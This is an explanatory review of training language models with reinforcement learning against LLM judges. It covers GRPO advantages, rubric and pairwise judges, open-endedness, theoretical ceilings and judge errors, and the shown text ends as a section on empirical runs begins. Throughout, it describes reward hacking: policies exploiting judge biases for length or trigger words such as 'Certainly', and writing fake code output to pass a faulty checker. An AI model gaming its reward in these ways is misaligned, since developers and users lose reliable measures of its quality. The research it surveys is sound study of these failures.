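# Can reinforcement learning with LLM judges produce open-ended generalisation beyond the training distribution?

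## How training against an LLM judge works, and what open-ended generalisation would mean

In reinforcement learning from an LLM judge, one language model (the LLM judge) scores the answers of another (the policy), and training makes the policy more likely to give answers that score well. Developers use this method for tasks that have no answer key, such as writing fiction, drafting a research plan or advising a patient. To check whether the training worked, researchers often have another model, usually a stronger one, score the trained policy. This model is called the reference judge, and the one used during training is called the training judge. Researchers treat the reference judge's scores as the true measure of quality, although these scores also come from a model.

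Training against an LLM judge extends an approach that had already worked in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer exactly. Training on such checks brought large gains in reasoning, but Wolfe reports in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that progress has been less uniform on tasks without them. An LLM judge can score almost any text, so in principle models could be trained in the same way on nearly any language task. However, the score may stop reflecting the quality of the text once a policy is trained on it.

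### The training loop

A training step starts with a prompt, such as a request for a short story. The policy, which is the model being trained, writes several answers, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. The judge scores every answer. An update rule then changes the policy's weights to make the higher-scoring answers more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. The process repeats with new prompts for hundreds or thousands of steps.

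Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, sampled 16 answers per prompt from a seven-billion-parameter model and scored them with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, sampled eight answers per prompt, had the judge score them from 0 to 9, and trained for up to 1,200 steps on a pool of about 117,000 prompts. Judging on this scale takes a lot of compute. When the judge wrote out its reasoning, Liu and colleagues needed as many machines to host it as to train the policy.

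Both groups used an update rule called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning by the Chinese company DeepSeek. An older rule, PPO, trains an extra network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer with the others written for the same prompt. The result of the comparison is the answer's advantage:

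advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the judge gives four stories the scores 6, 6, 7 and 9. The mean is 7, so the differences from it are −1, −1, 0 and +2. Their squares sum to 6, and dividing by four and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 1.22. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of −0.82, −0.82, 0 and +1.63. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) uses this form of the formula, in which the sum of squares is divided by the group size. Dividing by one less than the group size, as many statistics packages do by default, would give advantages of −0.71, −0.71, 0 and +1.41, which push the policy in the same direction.

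Every word of an answer receives that answer's advantage. The story that scored 9 becomes more likely as a whole, including its weak sentences, while the story that scored 7 is made neither more nor less likely. To discourage sudden large changes to the policy, GRPO clips the update so that changing any word's probability a lot in a single step brings little benefit. Most versions also add a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model, but Liu and colleagues left it out after finding that it brought no improvement.

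Because the formula divides by the spread of the scores, scores of 6.0, 6.0, 6.1 and 6.3 produce the same advantages as 6, 6, 7 and 9. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions on which the answers hardly vary. With an exact check, these are the questions the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. With a judge, a difference of a tenth of a point may be noise, yet here it affects training as much as a full point would. If all the answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

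GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score, so a judge that scores every answer two points too high does no harm. Even a half-point bias towards long answers does harm, because it favours them at every step and the effect accumulates. Since GRPO only compares answers within a group, it also reinforces the best of four stories when all four are bad.

### From human comparisons to machine scores

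In mathematics and programming, a program can compute the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", replaced the learned scoring model with a function that checks the output, for instance by comparing a final number with the known answer. Such a reward can still miss errors, as when faulty code passes weak tests, but the tone and length of a response do not affect it.

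For everything else, the reward originally came from people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots without giving them the score. People compared pairs of short stretches of behaviour, and a model trained on their choices supplied the reward. Feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions was enough. Reinforcement learning from human feedback applies the same method to language models. People pick the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their picks, and the policy trains against the reward model. This typically takes tens of thousands of human labels.

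Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human labels for harmfulness with a model's. The only human guidance on harmfulness was a list of roughly ten principles and a few worked examples. In the first stage, a model criticised its own harmful answers against a principle, rewrote them, and was trained on the rewrites. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model produced two answers to each harmful prompt, and a judge model chose the one that better fitted a principle. Those choices, mixed with human labels for helpfulness, trained a preference model that supplied the reward. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels for harmfulness.

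The language model in that design labelled data before reinforcement learning began. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) instead used an off-the-shelf model during reinforcement learning to rate each new answer from 1 to 10. They did this because a preference model can go stale. It is trained on answers from an early policy, and as the policy changes, it has to score text unlike anything in its training data. *DeepSeekMath* describes the same problem and retrains the reward model as the policy changes. An off-the-shelf judge avoids the narrow training set, but it isn't guaranteed to stay reliable on whatever the policy ends up writing.

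A judge does not seem to need to be stronger than the model it trains. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, on helpful dialogue, the same model served as the judge and the starting policy, and human raters preferred the trained policy to the starting one 66% of the time. A model can apparently learn from its own judgments if it is better at judging answers than at producing them, a difference known as the generation-verification gap.

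The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which shares only its title with Lambert's book, describes training against an LLM judge as replacing the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B with the probability that a model does. This leaves open how closely the two probabilities match and how the mismatch affects a policy trained on the model's preferences.

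### Forms of judge

The simplest judge returns a single score. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced a prompt that later judges followed, which tells a model to act as an impartial judge, explain its assessment and finish with a rating from 1 to 10. Whole numbers produce many ties, so Lee and colleagues, and later Liu and colleagues, averaged the scores the judge might have given, weighted by their probability. If the judge puts 60% of its probability on a 7 and 40% on an 8, the reward is 7.4.

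A pairwise judge compares two answers and picks the better one. This suits GRPO, which uses only the relative quality of answers to the same prompt. Judging every pair among eight answers takes 28 comparisons, while a pairwise knockout takes seven. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses knockout rounds to reduce the number of comparisons. It shuffles the answers and compares them in small groups, winners collect points and advance, and the points from several tournaments become the reward. The order in which the judge sees two answers can also affect its verdict, so Lee and colleagues, when labelling pairs, ran each comparison twice with the answers swapped.

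Yang and colleagues argue against single scores because a judge cannot keep one scale steady across prompts and stages of training. They also argue that a policy soon satisfies the easy, stylistic criteria, after which the scores bunch together. On a benchmark of long research reports, their untrained policy scored 32.1. Training on single scores raised this to 38.6 after one pass through the data, but it fell back to 32.1 after a second. Pairwise training reached 50.6, and the best tournament reached 55.1.

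The same model judged the training and marked the benchmark, so those figures measure how well each format passes on that model's preferences, which may differ from quality. Results also varied with the number of tournaments, from 46.0 with three to 55.1 with eight in one design. Absolute scoring can also work, since a variant of GRPO that used absolute scores for each criterion reached 50.7, level with pairwise comparison.

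A rubric is a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt, and the judge marks each as met or not met. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls such yes-or-no items atomic, because they test whether an answer does something, not how well it does it. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from a reference answer. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. For example, a medical question might have an essential criterion (weight 1.0), an important one (0.7) and a pitfall to avoid (0.9). An answer that meets the essential criterion and avoids the pitfall, but misses the important criterion, gets a reward of 1.9 / 2.6, or 0.73. The judge can also read the whole rubric and return one overall score, which did somewhat better in Gunjal and colleagues'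 training runs.

Gunjal and colleagues point out that a verifiable reward is a special case of a rubric, with a single criterion that a program can check. The similarity is limited, because a model still has to judge criteria such as "explains the risks clearly", and an answer earns no reward for qualities the rubric leaves out.

Any of these judges can also write out its reasoning before the verdict. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train judges to do this. They used comparisons whose correct verdict was known, so the judge's reward was verifiable. The trained judges listed criteria, wrote their own reference answer for comparison and rechecked whether the responses were correct.

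A judge's accuracy can be a misleading guide to which of these forms to use in training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings trained the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in seven of the eight that used the stronger of two judges, even though that judge's true-or-false verdicts agreed more often with a panel of larger models. This is probably because ratings produced fewer ties, which gave GRPO more differences in reward to learn from. Giving the verdict before the critique also trained the best policy in 12 of 16 settings. The policies were small, at under two billion parameters, and many of the differences were within the variation between repeated runs, so the ranking of formats is less certain than the general finding that a judge that is more accurate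 on a fixed test can be less useful in training.

### Reward hacking and the ceiling

According to Wolfe, LLM judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in a certain position and answers they wrote themselves, and they struggle to assess responses to problems they cannot solve. Training reinforces whatever the judge scores highly, so a policy can gain reward by exploiting these weaknesses.

Reward hacking occurs when the policy's reward rises while the quality the reward was meant to measure stalls or falls. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives an example from simulated traffic. Self-driving cars were rewarded for a high average speed on a road network, and they learned to block the on-ramps. This raised the average speed by keeping highway traffic flowing freely, but it left the drivers on the ramps stuck there indefinitely.

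Definitions of reward hacking differ on how poor the true reward must be. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect proxy for the true reward leads to poor true reward. *Correlated Proxies* counts a policy as hacking only if it ends up worse than the policy it began from. By that rule, a policy is not hacking if its true quality rises from 50 to 70 and then falls to 60 while its proxy reward keeps rising. The wider definition does count the fall from 70 to 60, which is what matters for whether training can continue.

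Skalse and colleagues also proved that almost no substitute reward is unhackable, where "unhackable" means that raising the substitute can never lower the true reward. Across all possible policies that vary their actions at random, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant, and so useless for training. The theorem shows that damaging policies exist, but not that a given training run will find them.

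A ceiling, a milder limit than reward hacking, is the level of true quality beyond which more training against a given judge brings no gain. Suppose a singer practises with a tuning app that shows a green light for any note within a quarter-tone of the right pitch. Practice helps until every note falls inside that band. After that the light is always green, so it can't guide the singer any closer to the pitch. Nothing has gone wrong with the singing, as it would have in reward hacking, but the app no longer helps improve it. The equivalent in GRPO is a group of answers with identical scores, which give the model no signal about which answers are better.

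### Open-endedness and the judge as observer

"Open-ended" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. A task is open-ended if many different answers can be good, while a process is open-ended if it keeps producing new and worthwhile things. Writing stories and research plans are open-ended tasks, but saying that training on them is an open-ended process is a much stronger claim.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define the process sense exactly. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as designs, papers or successive versions of a policy. An observer watches and tries to predict later artifacts from earlier ones. Write loss(t, T) for the observer's expected error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold:

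- Novelty: for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with loss(t, T′) greater than loss(t, T). Something harder to predict is always on its way.
- Learnability: for any t < t′ < T, loss(t′, T) is less than loss(t, T). Seeing more of the history always helps.

A television showing random static does not stay novel, because the observer soon learns that it is only static. A television that jumps between unrelated channels keeps surprising the observer but is not learnable, because past channels don't help predict the next one. Whether something counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. A mouse would find a series of aircraft designs novel but could not learn from it. An engineering student would find the series both novel and learnable, while an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace may find nothing new in it.

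Training against a judge puts the judge in the observer's place. Hughes and colleagues use the term "proxy observer" for an observer that is inside the system and steers it, and they suggest language models for this role. The true observer, for most purposes a person, is outside the system. A policy's output could therefore keep surprising the judge while people find it repetitive or unintelligible.

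An ordinary LLM judge is also a looser match for Hughes and colleagues' observer than it seems, because that observer predicts and learns, while the judge does neither. The judge's weights stay fixed, it scores the answers to one prompt with no memory of earlier ones, and its instructions seldom mention novelty. It can give a 9 to each of ten thousand competent versions of the same story. Any open-endedness would have to be a by-product of training for quality.

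Hughes and colleagues hold that models trained on a fixed body of text cannot be open-ended to an observer able to model that text, because the observer eventually finds nothing new in their output. This argument does not strictly apply to reinforcement learning, since the policy trains on its own changing output. But a fixed judge is itself the product of a fixed body of text, so the argument may still apply to the judge. Their remarks on the game of Go show that an observer can be too strong or too weak to find a system open-ended. An oracle that already knew perfect play would find no Go program's strategy new. An average player is surprised early on, but at some stage can no longer learn from the program's moves.

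### Four claims

The question of whether judge-based training generalises in an open-ended way runs together four claims, which need different evidence:

1. The policy improves on new prompts of the kind it trained on.
2. The policy improves on kinds of task that its training never covered.
3. The policy exceeds what the judge could produce.
4. The policy keeps improving, without a plateau.

Claim 1 is the most modest. Testing it requires prompts that were not used in training and a scorer other than the training judge, because a policy that has learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses will also do so on new prompts.

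Claim 2 needs an out-of-distribution test, meaning an evaluation on prompts, domains or task types that differ from those in training. It does not follow from claim 1, even when the reward is exact. *DeepSeekMath* trained on two families of school and competition problems and reported gains on every other mathematics benchmark it tried. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a wider range of tasks and did not find consistent gains. It trained two models from different families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, on the same mathematics data. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions. If transfer depends this heavily on the starting model when the reward contains no errors, a gain in one domain under an LLM judge is weak evidence about other domains.

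Claim 3 compares the policy's answers with the judge's own attempts at the same task. A policy could outperform its judge in this sense because recognising good work can be easier than producing it, just as many people can tell a good novel from a bad one without being able to write one. The policy might still stop improving once it reaches the limit of the judge's ability to recognise quality.

Average quality may also rise only because of sharpening, where training makes a model more likely to give the good answers it could already produce. *DeepSeekMath* reports signs of this. After training, the majority answer over many attempts was right more often, but the chance that at least one attempt was right did not improve.

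Open-endedness in Hughes and colleagues' sense requires claim 4, which no finite experiment can establish. They therefore distinguish systems that are open-ended without limit from systems that are open-ended up to some horizon. Their example of the second kind is AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, as the tasks and the size of its network became limiting. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) ask how a model can keep improving once it matches its supervisor. A rising reward curve does not establish that the model is still improving, because reward also rises under reward hacking, and under tournament scoring the curve measures only how answers compare with one another.

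## What theory says about whether a judge limits the model it trains

A judge can reward a good answer without being able to write one, so a policy could in principle become better than its judge. Several groups have worked out mathematically when this happens and when training stalls. Some of the apparent conflict between their results comes from different assumptions about the judge's mistakes. A policy can reach near-perfect accuracy when its judge errs at random, but it can stop improving after one round when equally frequent errors always fall on the same answers.

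### Why an imperfect judge might be enough

The argument that a judge does not limit the model it trains starts from the generation-verification gap, the idea that judging an answer can be easier than producing it. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three forms of this gap. In the computational form, checking a solution takes less work than finding it, as with a sudoku. In the factual form, a model confirms that Paris is the capital of France more reliably than it names the capital. In the aesthetic form, a person or a model recognises great prose but cannot write it.

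Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout to see how the factual gap arises. The models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the original answers collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly. A model may therefore be able to judge answers it cannot yet give or can no longer give. Aesthetic quality is hard to measure objectively, as the same paper notes, so the gap is plausible for fiction or essays but much harder to demonstrate.

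The judge does not have to assess each answer exactly, either. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the judge pushes the policy in the right direction if it tends to score the better ones higher. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, state a condition for this. Suppose training makes each answer more or less common in proportion to a weight based on the judge's score. Average quality rises if, on every prompt, the weights correlate positively with true quality. The gain on a prompt is

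gain in average quality = covariance of weight and quality / average weight

A weak correlation produces only a small gain per update, but these gains can add up. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 30% of the time, and a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 24 of the 30 right ones and 14 of the 70 wrong ones. If the model then trains on these 38 accepted answers until its own output has the same mix, it will be right 63% of the time (24 out of 38).

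If the judge's mistakes in each round are independent of its earlier ones, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 80/20, or 4. The odds go from 3:7 to 12:7, 48:7 and then 192:7, so accuracy rises from 30% to 63%, 87% and 96%. By the second round, the model is more accurate than the judge, whose verdicts are correct only 80% of the time. A judge that accepts 55% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones multiplies the odds by only 1.22 per round, but accuracy still reaches 76% after ten rounds and 96% after twenty.

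Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a similar result for GRPO itself. Write p for the share of answers that are wrong, and J for the rate at which the judge accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. In the example above, J is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. In an idealised version of GRPO with very small steps, p changes over time as

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

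where η is a learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and if it is below zero, wrong answers take over.

Noise in the judge's verdicts affects how fast the model improves. Late in training, ten times as many steps cut the model's remaining errors about a hundredfold if the judge never rejects a right answer, but only tenfold if it sometimes does.

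Experiments with artificial noise broadly support the theory. Rad and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model to write Python with randomly corrupted rewards. Its accuracy rose when J was above zero and fell when J was below zero. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports small losses from moderate noise. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with correct rewards averaged 48.4% over six benchmarks. Rejecting 10% of right answers at random lowered the average to 47.8%, and accepting 10% of wrong answers lowered it to 46.8%.

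The theory is somewhat too optimistic even about random errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and found that random errors also lower final accuracy when training has a fixed budget or a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Some models tolerate noise badly. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in one study that flipped the rewards on 30% of questions, although the theory predicts that this much noise only slows learning.

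### What happens when the errors repeat

If the judge in the example instead makes the same mistakes every time, accepting the same 14 wrong answers and rejecting the same 6 right ones, accuracy stops rising after the first round. That round still raises it to 63%, but from then on the model gives only answers that the judge accepts, so filtering removes nothing. In GRPO, every advantage would be zero.

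Accuracy can also fall because the model learns features of the answers it trains on, not just the answers themselves. If the 14 wrong answers share a confident opening, for example, the model may start using that opening elsewhere and so find more wrong answers that the judge accepts. Even if it finds no more, accuracy can fall when the judge makes both kinds of error. Suppose the judge always accepts the 14 wrong answers but has a 20% chance of rejecting a right answer each time it sees one. Each round after the first then multiplies the odds of a right answer by 0.8, so accuracy falls from 63% after the first round to 58% after the second, 52% after the third and 19% after the tenth.

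Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by planting errors in an exact checker for sums with decimals. Moderate random errors slowed training but barely changed the final accuracy. But when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under the correct checker. When the word was "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%.

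The two words came with different behaviour. The model could put "Certainly" in front of sound arithmetic, but when it used "python", it wrote something that looked like code and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with a "conditional advantage", the average true advantage of the answers that contain the trigger. Common triggers led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and usually to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before they could do harm.

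The kind of error a checker makes matters more than its error rate, and accepting bad answers that the model can learn to produce is especially dangerous. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the true one, and training reached a plateau. When it accepted only those on one side of the true answer, the range of accepted errors halved but the outcome was worse, probably because this pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate consistently. Another checker rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them, but training recovered because the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese.

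An LLM judge makes both random and systematic errors. Some mistakes come from randomness in sampling the verdict, and averaging several verdicts reduces them. Others, such as a preference for long answers or certain phrases, come from the judge's weights, so asking again tends to reproduce them. Using several judges helps less than their number suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges were equivalent to about two independent votes. Gaps in a judge's knowledge can also cause repeated errors. When Davidson and colleagues taught models a new answer to replace an old one, the models gave the new answer but still accepted both as correct.

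A fixed judge's accuracy may also change during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without access to the correct answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. J measured at the start of training can therefore be far too high later. In their survey, they found no theory of GRPO that covers errors the policy can learn to exploit, which are the errors most likely to matter with an LLM judge.

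*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a ceiling exists in a much simpler setting, linear regression. A model estimates unknown coefficients from a little real data. It then generates new data, a verifier discards the points that look implausible, and the model estimates the coefficients again from the rest. Suppose the true value of a coefficient is 10 and the verifier accepts points close to what a value of 9 would produce. The estimate settles at 9 whether it starts at 6 or at 9.8, so the first model improves and the second gets worse. A stricter verifier changes how fast the estimate reaches 9 but not the final value.

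Filtering still helped a lot when the starting model was poor. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits and retrained it for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. Its digits became about as sharp as those of a generator trained on the full 60,000 images.

Their theorem concerns data that a verifier keeps or discards, while reinforcement learning trains a model to maximise a score, which can be worse on open-ended tasks. Filtering by a judge that prefers long essays might settle at its preferred length, but if the judge's score keeps rising with length, a policy that maximises the score will keep writing longer essays.

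### How far training can move from the starting model

A judge can reward only what the policy writes, so the starting model may set a limit of its own. With the usual penalty for moving away from that model, training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting ones. For each prompt, the best possible policy is

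probability after training = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β means a weaker penalty, so the same difference in reward has a larger effect.

Because the formula multiplies the starting probability, an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, however highly the judge scores it. Language models give nearly every text some probability, but the multiplier may be too small to make a rare answer common. Suppose β is 0.1, a brilliant answer has a starting probability of one in a million and a reward of 1, and every other answer has a reward of 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of the brilliant answer by exp(5), or about 148. This raises its probability to about one in 6,700, so users would still almost never see it.

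For open-ended tasks, the relevant figure is the total probability of all answers with a given quality. Any particular thousand-word story is extremely improbable, but one in fifty of the model's stories might have a well-built plot, and training can easily make such stories common.

Real training can fall short of this optimum. With 16 answers per prompt, a one-in-a-million answer turns up about once in 62,500 groups, and the judge cannot reward it until it does. Rad and colleagues conclude from their equation that reinforcement learning can strengthen lines of reasoning the starting model already has but cannot reliably add new ones. They also predict that when several answers are equally right, the one that was most likely at the start crowds out the others. This would reduce variety in fiction, though it does little harm in arithmetic.

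Training can also move the model further than the formula implies. Developers may drop the penalty, as Liu and colleagues did, or measure it from the current policy, as in one form of the update that Song and colleagues describe. The multiplier then applies again in each round. With the same numbers as before, the probability of the brilliant answer would rise from 0.015% after one round to 2.2% after two and 77% after three.

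This calculation still assumes that the policy finds the answer. Exploration over many updates makes that more likely because the policy generalises. An update that makes one answer more likely also changes the probability of similar answers, including answers to other prompts. Many small improvements might therefore lead the policy to an answer the starting model would almost never have written, provided that each step is common enough to appear in a sample and the judge scores it above the previous one. Neither the penalised optimum nor Rad and colleagues' equation covers this, because both treat the possible answers as separate items that gain or lose probability.

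### What a model can learn from its own judgments

The question of whether a judge limits the model it trains is most pressing when a model judges itself, because no new information comes in from outside. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) suggests that such training can work because the model contains "hidden knowledge", meaning that it can recognise good answers that it seldom produces. Training the model on its own judgements, which the paper calls "sharpening", makes it produce those answers more often.

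The mathematical results on sharpening use the simplest form of self-judgment, the probability that the model assigns to a whole answer. This is easy to calculate for a given answer, but finding the most likely of all possible answers can be extremely hard, and a model that picks one word at a time often misses it. Sharpening succeeds when the trained model gives the most likely answer most of the time on nearly all prompts.

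How much work this takes depends on coverage, meaning how often the starting model already gives the answer in question. Huang and colleagues define a coverage coefficient as the average over prompts of 1 / (starting probability of the most likely answer). If that probability is one in a thousand on every prompt, the coefficient is 1,000. They prove that any method that only draws answers from the starting model and checks their probabilities needs, in the worst case, a number of samples that grows in proportion to this coefficient. That number could be enormous for a long text, because even the most likely version may be very improbable. They also analyse a looser goal that accepts any answer close enough to the most likely one, which needs much less coverage.

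Huang and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can get around the coverage limit if the algorithm adds a bonus for trying unfamiliar answers. This works only if what the model learns from some answers carries over to others in a regular way. Standard GRPO has no such bonus, and it is not known whether language models meet this condition on tasks such as fiction.

Sharpening also improves quality only if the answers the model rates highest are the best ones. That is a reasonable assumption for maths problems, where correct attempts reach the same answer and wrong ones vary. But if the task is to write a story, the one the model rates highest is probably conventional. The argument that training adds no new information does not apply when the judge is a separate model, because that judge may know things the policy does not.

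Song and colleagues measure how much a judge's knowledge is worth. They define the generation-verification gap as

gap = average quality after reweighting by the judge's scores − average quality before

For the judge that accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the gap in the first round is 33 percentage points (63 − 30). Training turns this gap into an improvement only if the updated policy reproduces the reweighted mix of answers closely enough.

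In their experiments, the gap varied greatly between tasks. On trivia questions it was below one percentage point for every model, even though the largest answered 41% of them correctly. This is compatible with the experiments on invented facts, because a model can recognise the right answer when offered it and still be unable to spot its own mistakes. On small sudoku puzzles, the largest models gained much from checking their own work, while smaller ones gained almost nothing. One 72-billion-parameter model solved 9% of the puzzles, and selecting answers by its own verdicts added 17 percentage points. The smaller models' results suggest that a task that is easy to check in theory may still be too hard for a given judge.

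When Song and colleagues used different models as judge and policy, a stronger judge widened the gap, while a stronger policy narrowed it because its mistakes were harder to detect. They then trained models repeatedly on selected answers that the models themselves had written to school maths problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. A judge that was useful for selecting among the starting model's answers could therefore add little once the model had improved.

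Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turn this pattern into equations. They track two quantities. U_s is the model's uncertainty about the answers it normally gives (the "solver"), and U_v is its uncertainty about the answers it selects as the best of several (the "verifier"). Lower uncertainty stands for greater ability. Both fall at a rate that depends on the difference between them:

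dU_s/dt = −αE and dU_v/dt = −βE, where E ≈ k(U_s − U_v) − b

Here β is a rate of improvement and has nothing to do with the penalty above. The solver improves faster than the verifier (α is greater than β), so the gap shrinks and progress slows exponentially. The solver's uncertainty levels off at

final U_s = (α × initial U_v − β × initial U_s + αb/k) / (α − β)

Suppose the solver starts at 10 and the verifier at 8, where lower is better, with α = 2, β = 1 and b = 0. Both end at 6, so the solver finishes better than the verifier started. Setting β to 0 is the closest match to training against a fixed judge, because the verifier's level never changes. The solver then stops at 8, the verifier's level.

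Over ten rounds of self-training on maths problems, these curves closely fitted the measured uncertainty of Phi-4-mini, a small model. Its accuracy on one set of training problems rose from 30% to 45%. However, the fit is weak evidence for a universal ceiling, because the equations assume that progress depends on a shrinking gap. Uncertainty is also a poor measure of quality in open-ended work. The training directly lowers the model's uncertainty about the answers it selects, so a model that became more confident in its clichés would appear to improve.

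The same equations imply that outside help can raise the plateau and that its timing matters little. When Sun and colleagues added answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, accuracy on the harder of two sets of maths problems rose by a further one to three points. On the easier set, accuracy hardly changed for one model and fell slightly for the other. The results differed only slightly depending on whether the answers were added early, late or evenly through training.

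### Why errors among the best answers do the most damage

A better judge should raise the limit on the policy it trains, but some improvements in a judge hardly affect the policy. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the judge's accuracy matters most among the highest-scoring answers. The formula for the penalised optimum uses the exponential of the reward, so training concentrates on the answers with the top scores. Confusing excellent answers with very good ones therefore misleads the policy about the answers it increasingly gives, while confusing bad answers with terrible ones does little harm because the policy soon stops giving either.

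To put numbers on this, they rank the starting model's answers from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) by true quality, and suppose that the judge puts some of them in the wrong order. The trained policy's average rank is also its win rate, the chance that its answer beats a random one from the starting model. Before training it is 50%. Their formula gives these win rates for a judge that is always accurate, one that reverses the order of the worst fifth of answers, and one that reverses the order of the best fifth:

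| β (smaller means more training pressure) | Accurate judge | Worst fifth reversed | Best fifth reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 81% | 81% | 79% |
| 0.07 | 93% | 93% | 85% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 99% | 81% |

Reversing the worst fifth makes no visible difference. Reversing the best fifth does little harm at first, but then the win rate peaks and falls while the judge's score keeps rising. This rise and fall resembles the over-optimisation curves that researchers have fitted to real training runs.

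The calculation assumes that the judge's score depends only on true quality and that no two ranks share a score. LLM judges break both assumptions, because they reward features such as length and often give several good answers the same top score. The formula therefore describes a judge that puts good answers in the wrong order, but it doesn't cover a policy that gets a top score with a bad answer. The general argument still applies in that case, since this is also an error among the highest-scoring answers, and a more serious one.

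Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then refined it by finding differences between two strong answers and turning them into new criteria. The answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in some versions and from a better model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in others. The most elaborate version used four pairs of answers from a range of excellent models. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini used the rubrics to score Qwen3-8B-Base's answers as it trained with GRPO.

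On medical prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy trained on the initial rubrics beat a stronger comparison model 22% of the time. This win rate stayed at 22% when the rubrics were refined with one pair of good answers, but rose to 27% with one pair of better answers and to 34% with four varied pairs. The policy's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics based on expert judgment, rose from 0.30 to 0.35. The trend was the same on general and financial prompts.

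Scores from the refined rubrics also matched GPT-4.1's preference between two answers more often. Agreement rose from 40% with the initial rubrics to 48% with the most elaborate ones for strong answers, and from 66% to 70% for weaker answers. Agreement on strong answers stayed below half partly because even the best rubrics often scored both answers the same, and ties counted as errors.

These results fit the theory, but other explanations are possible. Better answers may have improved the rubrics by bringing in knowledge from stronger models, as well as by sharpening distinctions among the best answers. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also decided the win rates, so part of the gain may reflect its preferences. In longer runs on medical and financial prompts, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then got worse on both the win rate and the benchmark. Refined rubrics delayed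 this decline but did not prevent it.

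## Training runs that report gains on open-ended benchmarks

In theory, an imperfect judge can greatly improve a policy. Most published training runs do report improvement, usually on benchmarks graded by another language model. On HealthBench, for example, a language model checks answers in 5,000 clinical conversations against physician-written criteria.

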